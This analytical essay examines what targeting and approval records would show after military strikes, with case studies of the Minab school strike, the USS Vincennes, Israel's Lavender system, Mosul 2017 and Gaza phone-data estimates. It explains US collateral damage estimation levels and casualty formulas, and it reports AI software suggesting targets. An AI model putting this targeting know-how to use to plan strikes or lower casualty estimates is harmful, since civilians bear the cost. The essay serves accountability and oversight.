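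By February 2026 the Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff, whose job was to look for civilians near targets, by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department, according to Bloomberg. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such an official might have noticed the playground, although several analysts had already reviewed the site without correcting the entry.

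### Disputed accounts of AI's role

In March, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said it was unclear whether American or Israeli use of AI had played a part in the strike on a school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people rather than AI. The compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision check that compares satellite images for changes. Semafor's experts did not know whether anyone had asked for one. If nobody did, the failure was that people skipped a check that AI could have made.

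In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they hurried to supply targets for the start of the war. A later CNN report, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats this and adds that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, The New Arab's retelling of CNN's first story, says the warnings were in the Pentagon's target-development platform.

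Bloomberg's September account gives AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told its reporters that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures and the staffing cuts. Maven had cut the time staff needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", is an overstatement, because the officials listed AI as one of several causes and overreliance is a fault in how people use software.

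Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is reasonable, since the wrong label came from a government database. The second is hard for anyone outside the inquiry to check. Erfan treats the functions that Palantir added afterwards as a sign that something had been missing. They do suggest that such a check was technically possible, but a company may improve a product after an accident without having been at fault. The expectation at Central Command is more troubling, because if staff believed that Maven checked for old data and Palantir believed that this was somebody else's job, possibly nobody was doing it.

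CNN's sources said commanders ignored warnings, while Bloomberg's said that a warning was never issued. Both accounts could be true, because the platform may have warned that many entries were old while Maven failed to detect that this entry conflicted with recent pictures. But the former official quoted by Reader Supported News said that the agencies build their target databases on Maven, so the alerts CNN described may have come from Maven. A recommendation record listing every warning, with its time and the program that issued it, would settle the matter.

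It would also show what task the software performed. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a Pentagon official describes Maven as choosing the best-placed unit to strike a given target and suggesting munitions and angles of attack. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's Claude, a language model running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Suggesting a target is a different task from suggesting how to strike it. The public accounts do not establish whether the software proposed the school as a target, moved it up a list that people had drawn up years before, or merely matched it to a missile.

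### The unpublished inquiry

The military learned quickly that it had hit the school. According to CNN, analysts finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the site. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators would interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

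Central Command did not order the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all relevant satellite pictures and other intelligence. Three sources told CNN that this stage almost always begins soon after a noteworthy strike, but it had not begun by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, because the incident needed investigators unconnected to any agency that might have had a role in the strike.

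The official's reason is fair, since the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the wrong label and should not judge its own work. But its analysts could have gathered and preserved the pictures without deciding who was at fault, and one of CNN's sources said the investigation could have used their review as evidence. Central Command also allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators learned from interviews. That made it harder for commanders who were still striking targets in Iran to avoid the same mistake.

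The investigating officer submitted a report in April. In July, the 25 senators asked for the complete report for Congress and an unclassified version for the public. Senator Kaine (2026) separately asked what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. According to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026), the Pentagon had not confirmed the delay, and the findings were still unreleased on 16 October. Whether the Pentagon has published them since the election remains unconfirmed.

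### What a perfect log would have shown

If the targeting software had kept a complete recommendation record for Minab, the record would have contained the entry that labelled the building a military site and the date of the pictures behind it. The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that those pictures were seven years old. The record would also have included any warning about old data, the version of Maven, the rank of the target and the weapon the software proposed. Investigators could then tell which account of AI's role was right.

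The record would not have contained the analyst's note from 2019, because the software had no connection to the tool that held it. The recommendation might also have had a high confidence score, since all the data the software could access might have indicated that the building belonged to a naval base. A reviewer who read only this record would find old data, perhaps with a warning attached, and a recommendation that followed from it. They could reasonably conclude that nobody in the American military had known about the school.

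That conclusion would be wrong, and the error affects the legal result. State responsibility can depend on whether a check was feasible, and feasibility is much easier to show when the state's own analyst had already written down the answer. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The US State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

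A list of the sources the software could search would help somewhat, because a reviewer who knew which tools the analysts used could notice that one was missing and search it separately. The history of the database entry would help more. If each later reviewer of the site had recorded their name, the date and the pictures they opened, investigators could see whether anyone had looked at a recent image or had simply renewed the old label, and officers could have checked this before the strike.

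Connecting the databases would bring the missing information into the record and might also prevent the attack. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to automatically check each target against public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. At Minab, such a check might have found the school. But warnings lose their value when most targets have one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so a warning based on age alone could have appeared on a large share of entries. Commanders who strike 1,000 targets in a day will not stop for each warning. A specific message, such as "an analyst reported in 2019 that this is a school", is much harder to dismiss than a general warning that the data are old.

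Investigators should secure every system that holds information about the site, including those with no link to the targeting software. In the invented strike, an analyst's note about Building 14 would probably be stored on a server at headquarters or further from the fighting, where it would survive the attack on the command vehicle. But without the recommendation record, investigators could not tell whether the software had used the note.

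## Recording what the person saw, knew and approved

The software in the invented strike might have logged the officer's approval as "14:06:10, Building 14, approved". That entry proves only that somebody pressed a button, but a reviewer could easily take it as proof of four facts.

| Fact | What can record it | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody pressed the approval button | An automatic log entry with the time | Whether the person meant to press it |
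| A particular officer pressed it | An individual log-in, with a card and PIN | Whether a colleague was using that officer's open session |
| The officer had seen certain information | Copies of the screen and a list of the files opened | Whether the officer read it, and what people said aloud |
| The officer exercised judgment | Time spent, a written reason, legal advice and any dissent | What the officer actually thought |

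### Who pressed the button

With individual log-ins, each officer has an account, and the software records the account name with every action. In a busy command post, people change seats and leave sessions open because logging in again takes time. To confirm who is approving, the software can ask for the PIN again at the moment of approval, which takes a few seconds.

The record also needs to show the officer's legal authority to order the strike, which is different from permission to press a button in the software. The entry should identify the written delegation the officer relied on, with its date and limits. The vehicle needs its own dated copy because jamming would prevent it from checking with headquarters whether the delegation was still in force.

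New military software may lack even the basic controls. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army system, built by Anduril, Palantir and other companies, that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo about an early version. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that the memo said the Army should treat the system as a "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg (2025) quotes the memo as saying "We cannot see what users are doing". Particle News' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* says two of the findings behind that statement were that any authorised user had unrestricted access to the data and that the system did not log activity.

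The memo was about security, but the same faults would also keep a strike review from succeeding. Without an activity log, a reviewer could not tell which user had approved a strike. Because every user could open everything, the reviewer could not use access rights to narrow down what each person might have seen.

Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army replied that it had mitigated several of the risks. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said most of the problems took days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work. Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said the assessment had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform.

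Early prototypes often have such gaps, and armies assess them to find the gaps before soldiers depend on the software. The US Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) reports that NGC2 was moving from prototyping to delivery by June 2026. But adding a log later does not recover what users did before it existed, so a reviewer would need to know when logging began in the version a particular unit used.

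### What was on the screen

The recommendation record shows what the software produced, but not necessarily what the officer saw. A warning may have been behind another window, or the officer may have zoomed the map in so far that the neighbouring house was off the screen. A screen capture preserves what was on the display at a given moment.

A single screen capture at 14:06 could still miss something the officer opened and closed at 14:04. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for software that helps guard a military camp. The officer sees small video windows of possible threats and must click on one to open the details, including an explanation of the software's threat analysis. If the record held only the final screen, a reviewer could not tell whether the officer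 had opened the explanation.

The software could save a screenshot each time the user opens or closes a window. Ten screenshots at 500 kilobytes each would take up 5 megabytes, while four minutes of continuous screen video at two megabits per second would take up 60 megabytes.

A screen capture proves that information was on the display, but not that the officer read it, and it omits everything the officer heard. Both limits mattered in the investigation of the USS Vincennes, which had unusually good computer records.

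### The Vincennes recordings and the crew's memories

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results, but the crew had to decide what type each one was.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. A sailor reported a radio identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others began to call the aircraft an F-14. Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between first radar detection and missile impact.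 Captain Will Rogers knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the captain began to hear reports over an internal voice circuit that it was descending. They came from the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who followed aircraft on a console. A descent towards the ship suggested an attack, while a steady climb suggested an airliner that had just taken off.

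The ship's computers had recorded the radar data on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, where technicians copied them with almost no loss. Investigators then compared the recorded altitudes with the crew's recollections.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude that crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
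| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one sailor); 7,700 feet (another) |
| 10 nautical miles, at missile launch | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and falling (one sailor); 7,800 feet (another) |

The airliner had climbed continuously until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Crew members on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, also saw it climbing. But the sailor who remembered 7,800 feet told investigators, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind."

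Investigators found that the number probably came from the falling wreckage, which passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile struck. At least one crew member had apparently remembered a real reading but thought it came before the launch.

Without the tapes, people might well have accepted the wrong account. The ship's written report that evening put the plane at 7,800 feet and descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. Several witnesses sincerely agreed with this version.

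The tapes also recorded the buttons that many console operators pressed and the information available on their displays. Investigators could therefore determine that the coordinator's display would have shown the altitude rising while he reported it falling, but not why he reported it that way.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which a person under stress who is convinced that an attack is coming may reject information that does not fit. Fogarty offered two simpler possibilities. The coordinator might have read out only the distance, which really was falling, and his listeners might have mistaken it for altitude, or he might have confused the two numbers on his display. Crowe wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the reports with the data. A recording of the voice circuit could have ruled out at least one explanation, but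 investigators depended on what people remembered saying and hearing in these exchanges.

The evidence was poorest for the three most important people: the captain, his main air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer. Technicians could not extract data from the display system they used, so nobody could reconstruct what they did at their consoles. Even a perfect copy of the captain's large screen would not have shown the altitude, because that screen could not display altitude in real time and he had it focused on the small boats. The captain relied on what his adviser told him. The adviser had the correct altitude available on a small display directly in front of him but trusted the spoken reports.

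The tapes could also mislead by what they left out. They did not contain the code that had prompted the F-14 report, but several sailors said they had seen it on a separate indicator, whose readings did not always enter the main system. Investigators concluded that the indicator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because its operator had left it pointed there for almost 90 seconds. A reviewer who relied only on the tapes might have accused those sailors of inventing the code. An approval record should therefore list the displays and voice circuits it does not cover.

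The senior commander in the area, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had agreed that the Vincennes could engage if it warned the aircraft first. He had no usable real-time data link to the ship and could not check what its crew told him. A record showing only that he agreed would look like independent confirmation, although his agreement rested on the ship's own mistaken identification. When a superior approves a strike, the record should include the wording of the request.

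The reviewers never agreed on how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one detail had determined the decision to fire, and Rogers testified that it was one piece of information among many. Only 20 to 30 seconds had passed between the first report of a descent and that decision.

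### What a 20-second check can prove

Software can easily record how long an officer spends on a recommendation, but that time is hard to interpret, as the dispute over the Israeli system Lavender shows.

Lavender uses machine learning to score residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). An investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), reported that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, staff had earlier checked a sample of the names but reportedly stopped after two weeks, when the sample indicated 90% accuracy.

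Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being listed in it cannot be the sole basis for attacking a person. According to the IDF, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike after assessing that particular attack.

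The Israeli military describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they say happened in practice. Under either account, the log could contain an approval for every target. An intelligence official quoted by the NZ Herald said an officer must sign off on every recommendation from such systems. Those signatures alone would not show whether the officer had examined the intelligence or only checked that the target was male.

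The 20 seconds may also have been only one part of the process. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) asks whether analysts vetted the names further before passing them to the team that handled the strike. If somebody else had spent an hour vetting the same person, a quick final check would be much less worrying. The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own habit. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The Israeli statement explains who must take part but gives no checking times or rejection figures.

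Still, a short viewing time can disprove some claims. At 240 words a minute, a person reads 80 words in 20 seconds, so an officer who opened a file for 20 seconds did not read a ten-page report in that sitting. What the officer checked also matters. If 90% of 1,000 names were correct, 100 were wrong, and checking only that each target was male would miss any male civilians among those 100. It might catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake.

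A long time spent on a recommendation proves much less than a short one, because the officer may have left it open while answering the radio. Even a short check can be reasonable if the officer has been watching the same building all morning. To interpret the time, a reviewer needs to know which files the officer opened and what the officer had already seen.

In the hypothetical strike, a detailed log might show that the recommendation was on the screen for only 40 seconds of the officer's four minutes.

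### Reasons, advice and dissent

A short written reason gives a reviewer something to test. Suppose the officer had typed, "Two trucks entered at 13:57. No people visible since 13:55." An investigator with the drone video could check both statements. A menu entry such as "valid military target" contains nothing to check and looks the same for every strike. Officers under pressure may paste the same sentence into 50 approvals, but the repetition would suggest they were not considering each target separately.

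The officer should also record the rule that permitted the attack, because that rule determines which facts a reviewer must examine. If the officer approved Building 14 as a planned target, the main issue is whether it was a military objective. If the brigade attacked in self-defence, the reviewer must also ask what threat the officer perceived.

A record of legal advice should include the question, the facts that the lawyer received, the answer and the time. The word "cleared" is not enough, because the advice depends on those facts. For example, a lawyer may have been told that a building was an empty vehicle depot when it was not. Armed forces often keep legal advice confidential, so they could store its content separately and state in the approval record only that a lawyer gave advice, and when.

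Dissent is the easiest part of the record to lose. On the Vincennes, an officer who saw the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, to the captain and his adviser. The captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. The radar data could not show the warning or the gesture, but the investigation could report both because people from the control room survived to describe them. In the invented strike, the attack on the command vehicle might have killed everyone who had heard a similar warning.

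Targeting software could include a button for objecting or asking for more time. The software would save the person's name, the time and a short comment, and require the approver to reply. A reply would have recorded what Rogers thought of the warning, whereas his raised hand showed only that he had heard it.

People also have to feel free to use such a button. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* (2024) described a report that an emphasis on technology had eroded a "culture of warning" in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, in which even low-level analysts could brief top commanders about their concerns. Ynetnews reported that the change included dismissing officers who criticised the adoption of AI. In a unit with that reputation, an empty dissent field could mean that the person agreed or that they were afraid to object.

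### Whether approval logs put the blame on junior officers

A detailed approval log records the most about the officer at the end of the process, including their name, how many seconds they took and any warning they left unopened. It may record nothing about the general who demanded more targets or the official who bought the software. *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Khyati Singh, Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that people cannot exercise real control if they lack the time or information to contest a confident recommendation. The law may then hold them responsible for results they could not realistically prevent.

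The aftermath of the Vincennes case gives this serious objection some support. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators. Fogarty recommended that nobody face discipline, but Crist issued a letter of censure to one person, the air-warfare adviser, for not verifying the information he passed to the captain. Crowe opposed the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn.

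The US Department of Defense investigation also collected evidence about the adviser's working conditions. The captain had given him a second job as a radio talker, reporting to the senior commander on both the air and sea battles. An inexperienced officer had taken over the post that should have provided a double check. So many people were using the internal voice circuit that information was hard to get across. The large screen could not show altitude, a design fault that Fogarty and Crowe wanted the Navy to address. The adviser could have read the altitude on the small display in front of him, but other people had made his mistake more likely.

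Approval records should therefore cover the officer's actions and working conditions, starting with workload. The software can save the number of recommendations waiting, the length of the shift and any other alerts on the screen. If seven recommendations were waiting during the officer's four minutes in the invented strike, the officer had an average of 34 seconds for each. A reviewer would then have to ask who decided that one person could handle them.

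Rejection rates help show whether officers could disagree in practice. An officer who rejects two recommendations out of 1,000 may have excellent software or may not be checking. A separate team could find out which by re-examining a random sample of the recommendations. If it found that about one in ten was wrong, the officer's checks were catching almost none of the errors. If every officer in the unit had a similarly low rejection rate, the cause would probably be the unit's methods or orders rather than one officer's carelessness. The record should also state what happened after each rejection, because an officer whose superior reversed ten of twelve rejections had little real power to refuse.

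Records of superiors' instructions can show where pressure to produce targets came from. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said that superiors were "always pressuring us" to provide more targets. A source cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues said that staff felt judged by the number of targets they generated. If a force preserves its orders, quotas and general approvals, a reviewer can compare them with the time officers spent on recommendations and the number they rejected. Much of this pressure is spoken, so officers need a way to record oral instructions without the people who gave them being able to delete the record.

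These measures have weaknesses. If commanders judge officers by their rejection rates, some officers will reject a few recommendations to look careful. Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when other information contradicts it. An officer with plenty of time and freedom could still accept a bad recommendation because of this bias, and a light workload would then make the officer look worse.

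But removing the name of a junior officer who had no real choice from the log would not help that officer. The force could still choose whom to blame, and the officer would have no evidence of the queue or the orders. Assaad and Dorsey call for research that maps the decision points in targeting and clarifies the commander's role at each. With such a map, the record could name the people who set the staffing level and the display threshold, as well as the person who approved the strike.

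Where a force keeps these records also affects who takes the blame. In the invented strike, the log of waiting recommendations was in the command vehicle. If the only surviving record is a message on another vehicle's computer with the officer's name and "approved", the reviewer will know whom to question but not what the officer was facing at 14:06. Copies of the staff roster and standing orders at headquarters could supply part of that context.

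## Recording the collateral damage estimate

The officer who approved the strike on Building 14 also had to judge how many civilians it might kill. The collateral damage estimate (CDE) is the main record of that judgment. Staff produce it from a few measurements and many assumptions, so a reviewer who finds only the result can learn what figure the officer received, but not whether it was reasonable.

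### The American method

The fullest public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all US forces. NATO doctrine refers its staff to the next version, which the trade publication Defense Daily reports is classified. The current method may therefore differ in places from the one described here.

The method starts with five questions:

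1. Has the force positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards, such as toxic chemicals, within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still achieve the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

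According to a footnote to the first question, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. If the staff have the wrong building, accurate answers to the other questions won't correct the mistake.

An analyst answers the second question by drawing a hazard area around the target and looking for protected objects inside it. The no-strike list helps, but American forces keep it in MIDB, the database that still labelled the school at Minab as a military site. A check of the list alone would probably have missed the school. Analysts must therefore search recent pictures for protected objects that the list omits. If they have no pictures less than 90 days old, they must tell the commander about the added risk. The Minab pictures were reportedly much older, but public accounts do not establish whether a commander received this warning.

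The analyst then works through up to five levels, stopping at the first that gives a "low" result. At the first four levels, "low" means no protected object lies inside the hazard area.

| Level | What the analyst does | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draws one large hazard area that covers almost any conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Uses a distance for guided weapons as a group | Guided weapons only |
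| 3 | Chooses a particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, or one with a smaller hazard distance |
| 4 | Considers how nearby buildings would withstand the blast, usually with a delayed fuse | That warhead, with the fuse setting used in the analysis |
| 5 | Estimates the number of casualties | An attack within the casualty limit, sometimes only at certain hours |

The meaning of "low" depends on the level. At the first three levels, a person standing in the open at the edge of the hazard area has a less than 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 is based on structural damage instead, because it assumes that civilians are indoors. A record containing only "CDE low" omits that assumption.

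At level 5, the analyst makes this calculation for each building affected:

*casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The number of people comes from a regional table with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is either 1, which counts everyone in the affected area, or 0.25, which applies mainly to buildings that only the outer half of the hazard area touches. The analyst adds the results and rounds up.

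The analyst counts people inside the target only if the building is dual-use, meaning that it also serves civilians or that civilians work there, or if intelligence indicates that human shields are present. If the staff class a building as purely military, the worksheet has no line for recording a family sheltering inside.

Under the 2015 version, the analyst compared the total with a limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the daytime estimate exceeded the limit but the nighttime estimate did not, the result was "low", with attacks restricted to night. This could explain the night-only restriction in the first section's sample target entry. If every estimate exceeded the limit, the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it.

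A record that a senior commander raised the limit may show little about how closely that commander examined the strike. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the war against Islamic State (ISIS), told Defense Daily about waking the head of Central Command at night to ask for a limit of 15. His superior always told him to do what he thought best. Gersten meant this as praise for a superior who trusted his judgement, but a reviewer would need to know what the senior officer had been told before answering.

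The Pentagon stopped using the cut-off value in 2018 because it found the value neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that the limits had at least made commanders think about civilians on the ground. Without a fixed number, the record has to include the commander's reasons for accepting or referring an estimate. French joint doctrine (CICDE, 2014) similarly treats the estimation method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework.

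### What the method leaves out

The estimate assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require no estimate for tank guns and other weapons fired directly at a target from the ground, or for aircraft-mounted direct-fire guns and rockets up to 105 millimetres. These weapons are exempt because the danger comes from where the rounds land rather than from the size of each explosion.

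A US review of a March 2017 strike on a possible car bomb in Mosul, in a file published by Airwars (2022), relied on this exclusion. The reviewers cited the instruction's 2012 version, although the 2015 version had replaced it more than a year before the strike. The exclusion may have been the same in both, but a later reader has to know which rules the staff followed.

The method also excludes secondary explosions, which happen when a weapon sets off ammunition, fuel or explosives at the target. According to the instruction, nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage they cause, though commanders must still keep the risk in mind. The exclusion is reasonable, since an analyst rarely knows what is stored in a building, but it means that an estimate can follow every rule and still be far too low.

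### What a reviewer needs to repeat the estimate

Doctrine already requires some of the necessary records. Analysts must put certain assumptions in the electronic target folder and mark any information about people's daily movements on the image that accompanies the estimate. However, they may explain some uncertainties to the commander aloud, and those might go unrecorded. A target slide that CENTCOM released for the 2015 strike at Hawija, Iraq, has headings for CDE concerns and strike restrictions, but a reviewer would need more information to redo the calculation.

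For the invented strike, suppose Building 14 repaired both civilian lorries and military vehicles, so the staff classed it as dual-use. The record could then contain these entries.

| Item | Invented entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim point | Centre of the roof, with coordinates | To redraw the hazard area |
| Weapon and fuse | Small guided missile, delayed fuse | To look up the hazard distance |
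| Hazard distance | 60 metres, from the 2026 tables | To use the same figures, since new tables appear every year |
| Building type | Concrete, one floor, 100 by 50 feet, dual-use | To calculate floor area and decide whether the people inside count |
| Population assumption | Repair garage: 0.6 people per 1,000 square feet | To check the number against what the brigade knew |
| Time of day | Day | To choose the right column of the table |
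| Data date | Database entry 14 months old; video from 13:55 to 14:02 | To judge whether the assumptions were out of date |
| Software version | Estimation program 3.1 | To find errors in the program or its tables |
| Written doubt | "Cannot see inside the building" | To learn what the staff were unsure about |

The nearest house is 75 metres away, outside the hazard area, so only the people in Building 14 count. The floor area is 5,000 square feet, and the casualty factor for a dual-use target is 1. The estimate is therefore 5 × 0.6 × 1, or three casualties.

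The table below changes only the population assumption. The densities are invented, because the released instruction contains a blank population table.

| Assumption about the building | People per 1,000 square feet | Estimated casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Repair garage | 0.6 | 3 |
| Ordinary flats | 3 | 15 |
| Several families sheltering together | 12 | 60 |

If the brigade could accept up to ten casualties on its own authority, the officer could approve the strike under the first assumption but would have to ask headquarters under the other two. Jamming made it impossible to ask at 14:06. Under either of those two assumptions, the officer would have had to wait, change the attack or drop the target, so the staff had a reason to prefer the lowest number. A reviewer who could see the 0.6 would know to ask who chose it and whether anyone had read the patrol report about families moving in.

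The recent drone video would probably satisfy a rule about the age of pictures, but seven minutes of video of a roof can't show how many people are under it.

### The Mosul strike of 17 March 2017

That morning, Iraqi special forces were attacking the ISIS-held al-Jadidah district of Mosul. Two ISIS snipers were firing at them from the second floor of a building. At 8.24 a.m. a coalition aircraft dropped one bomb on the building, which collapsed on the families sheltering below.

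Early reports of the death toll varied widely. A US casualty file published by Airwars (2022) records claims of 230 to 520 killed. The Iraqi military put the number at 61 and blamed ISIS, while Iraqi civil defence workers reported at least 137 bodies. Investigators also had to determine which strike was responsible, because coalition aircraft had carried out 12 strikes in the same neighbourhood that day, according to Air Force Times' *U.S. military* (2017).

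In *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017), Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the US investigation, found that the strike had killed 105 civilians, 101 in the building and four next door. According to witnesses and news reports, another 36 people were there, but investigators could not establish what had happened to them.

The bomb was a GBU-38, a guided weapon with a delayed fuse and 192 pounds of explosive. The officer who approved the strike expected its effects to stay on the second floor. After the strike, engineers and weapons specialists calculated that the bomb should have damaged no more than 16–20% of the building. That percentage supports the officer's expectation but was not part of the pre-strike estimate. Isler's summary gives no CDE level, casualty estimate or population assumption, so an outside reader cannot repeat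 the original calculation.

Isler concluded that the bomb had set off a large quantity of explosives that ISIS had placed in the building. The evidence came from several places:

- The bomb entered at the front of the roof, but the crater and the main structural damage were at the back.
- A bomb-disposal team found traces of nitroglycerin and PETN, an explosive common in detonating cord. These did not match the contents of a GBU-38.
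- Specialists judged the damage far too great for one such bomb. They put the ISIS explosives at more than four times its explosive weight, or over 768 pounds.

The physical evidence for a second explosion is fairly strong, because the chemistry and the position of the crater both point to one without relying on anyone's memory. The amount of explosive is less certain, since specialists inferred it from the damage. The coalition was investigating its own strike, so outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if they could examine the samples and calculations.

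This evidence explains why the building fell, but it doesn't settle whether the officer should have expected civilians inside. According to Isler, a well-known resident had invited displaced neighbours to take refuge in his home, and between 101 and 137 people were on the lower floors. Iraqi soldiers had watched the area for three days without seeing them enter. ISIS fighters had also knocked holes through the walls between buildings, so people could move between them without going outside.

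Defense Daily later reported that bad weather had prevented continuous video surveillance of the building for two days before the strike, and that information sent to Central Command beforehand conflicted on whether there was a high risk of civilian casualties. The summary omits both facts. Isler had also written that the officer would not have approved the strike if he had known how many civilians were there. The approval therefore depended on the population assumption, and a written note of the missing video or the conflicting information would have shown how much the officer had been told about the uncertainty.

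Isler decided that the officer could not have predicted the effect of the explosives in the building. That is convincing for the quantity involved, but the coalition had seen ISIS preparing car bombs and planting other explosives in the area, so it knew the general risk. One line in the estimate, such as "explosives possible inside, not included in the figure", would have shown a reviewer whether anyone had considered that risk.

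### Population estimates from phone data in Gaza

Software can replace a fixed population table with an estimate from recent data, which could be an improvement. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that planners for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had used old census figures. He favoured using combined mobile phone data to see when people were in an area.

The Israeli military used phone data on a large scale in Gaza. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, describes a model that 17 soldiers and officials said officers routinely used when they lacked better information. It worked in three steps:

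1. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size, and used signals from phone towers to estimate how many phones were working in each.
2. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained.
3. To estimate the number of civilians in a building, officers usually assumed that its pre-war residents had left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector.

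Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war and phone use in the sector has fallen by 75%. The model would estimate that ten people remain. If half the remaining residents have no power for their phones, 20 are actually still there. If 60 displaced relatives have also moved in, the building holds 80 people. Early in the war, officers could approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, so the model's estimate would fall within the limit even though the true number was four times as high as the limit allowed.

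Both errors reflect weaknesses that officers described to Kingsley. Power cuts and network failures were common in Gaza, and the model did not account for people gathering in large groups during a war, as they had in the house in Mosul. Phone signals could also place a person in the wrong neighbourhood. A power cut in one sector lowers the estimate for every building there, whereas an analyst who misjudges one building affects only that building's estimate.

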